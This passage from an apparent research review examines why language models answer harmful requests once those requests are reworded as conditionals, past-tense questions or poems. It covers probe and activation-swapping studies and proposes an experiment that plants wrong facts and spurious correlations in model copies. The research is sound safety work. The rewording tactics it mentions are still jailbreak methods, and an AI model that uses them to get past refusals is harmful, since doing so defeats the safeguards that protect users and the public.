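Further checks by Wang and colleagues show that a high score on familiar prompts means little. Probes on a model's first layer, which has hardly begun to combine words into meanings, scored 94% to 98% on familiar collections of prompts. On an unfamiliar collection, probes at the first, middle and last layers all caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts. Results were similar for models with and without instruction training, so safety training is unlikely to be the cause.

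Plots of the activations also placed harmful prompts next to the cleaned versions that kept their wording. Wang and colleagues infer that the activations reflect structure more than meaning. But such plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, and a model could represent harm along a less prominent direction. A probe's failure or success doesn't prove whether the model understands harm.

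The *Mood Matters* probe was right about 70% of the time in every grammatical form. Its task was harder, but it could still have relied on vocabulary. Training a classifier that only counts words on the same requests would help check this. If that classifier also scored about 70% in every form, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model recognises harm.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a prompt is harmful, without using probes. Three of the models in Wang and colleagues' study did this very well, but only on prompts with standard wordings. It would be more relevant to ask about conditionals, past-tense questions and poems that the same model had answered. Even then, a correct verdict would show only that the model can judge harm when asked. The models in Shi's study could nearly always state a new fact when asked, but often failed to use it in the next step.

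Shi's activation-swapping experiment suggests a better test. A researcher could take a harmful request that a model refuses when it is phrased as a command but answers when it is phrased as a conditional, then copy the harm signal from the command into the conditional. If the model now refuses, the conditional phrasing had weakened its recognition of harm. If it still answers, the fault lies between recognising harm and refusing. The work that separated harm from refusal inside chat models comes close to this test, but its main steering experiment used harmless requests.

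The retraining in *Mood Matters* is some indirect evidence that the base model could already recognize harm, because such a small share of safety examples probably wouldn't have been enough otherwise. However, the model may have partly learned to be cautious about certain subjects.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

None of these studies repaired a pattern failure and a knowledge failure in the same model under the same conditions, so the evidence on which is harder to fix is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues come closest, by asking why filtering worked for biology when other teams had less success with it. Those teams had filtered toxic and generally harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain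 for harmful purposes.

They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their explanation is that a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text, and may need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, which came from models that differed in size, data and filters. It also compares knowledge with willingness to help, and a surface shortcut is only one reason why a willing model might answer a harmful request.

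To compare the two kinds of failure directly, experimenters would plant wrong facts and spurious correlations in copies of one model, then repair both with the same number of examples. They would test each repair on wordings not used to make it, count the other changes in the model's behavior, and give the same people the same amount of time to try to break it. They should also vary the number of examples, because a repair that needs fewer examples to work on familiar wordings may not need fewer to work on new ones.
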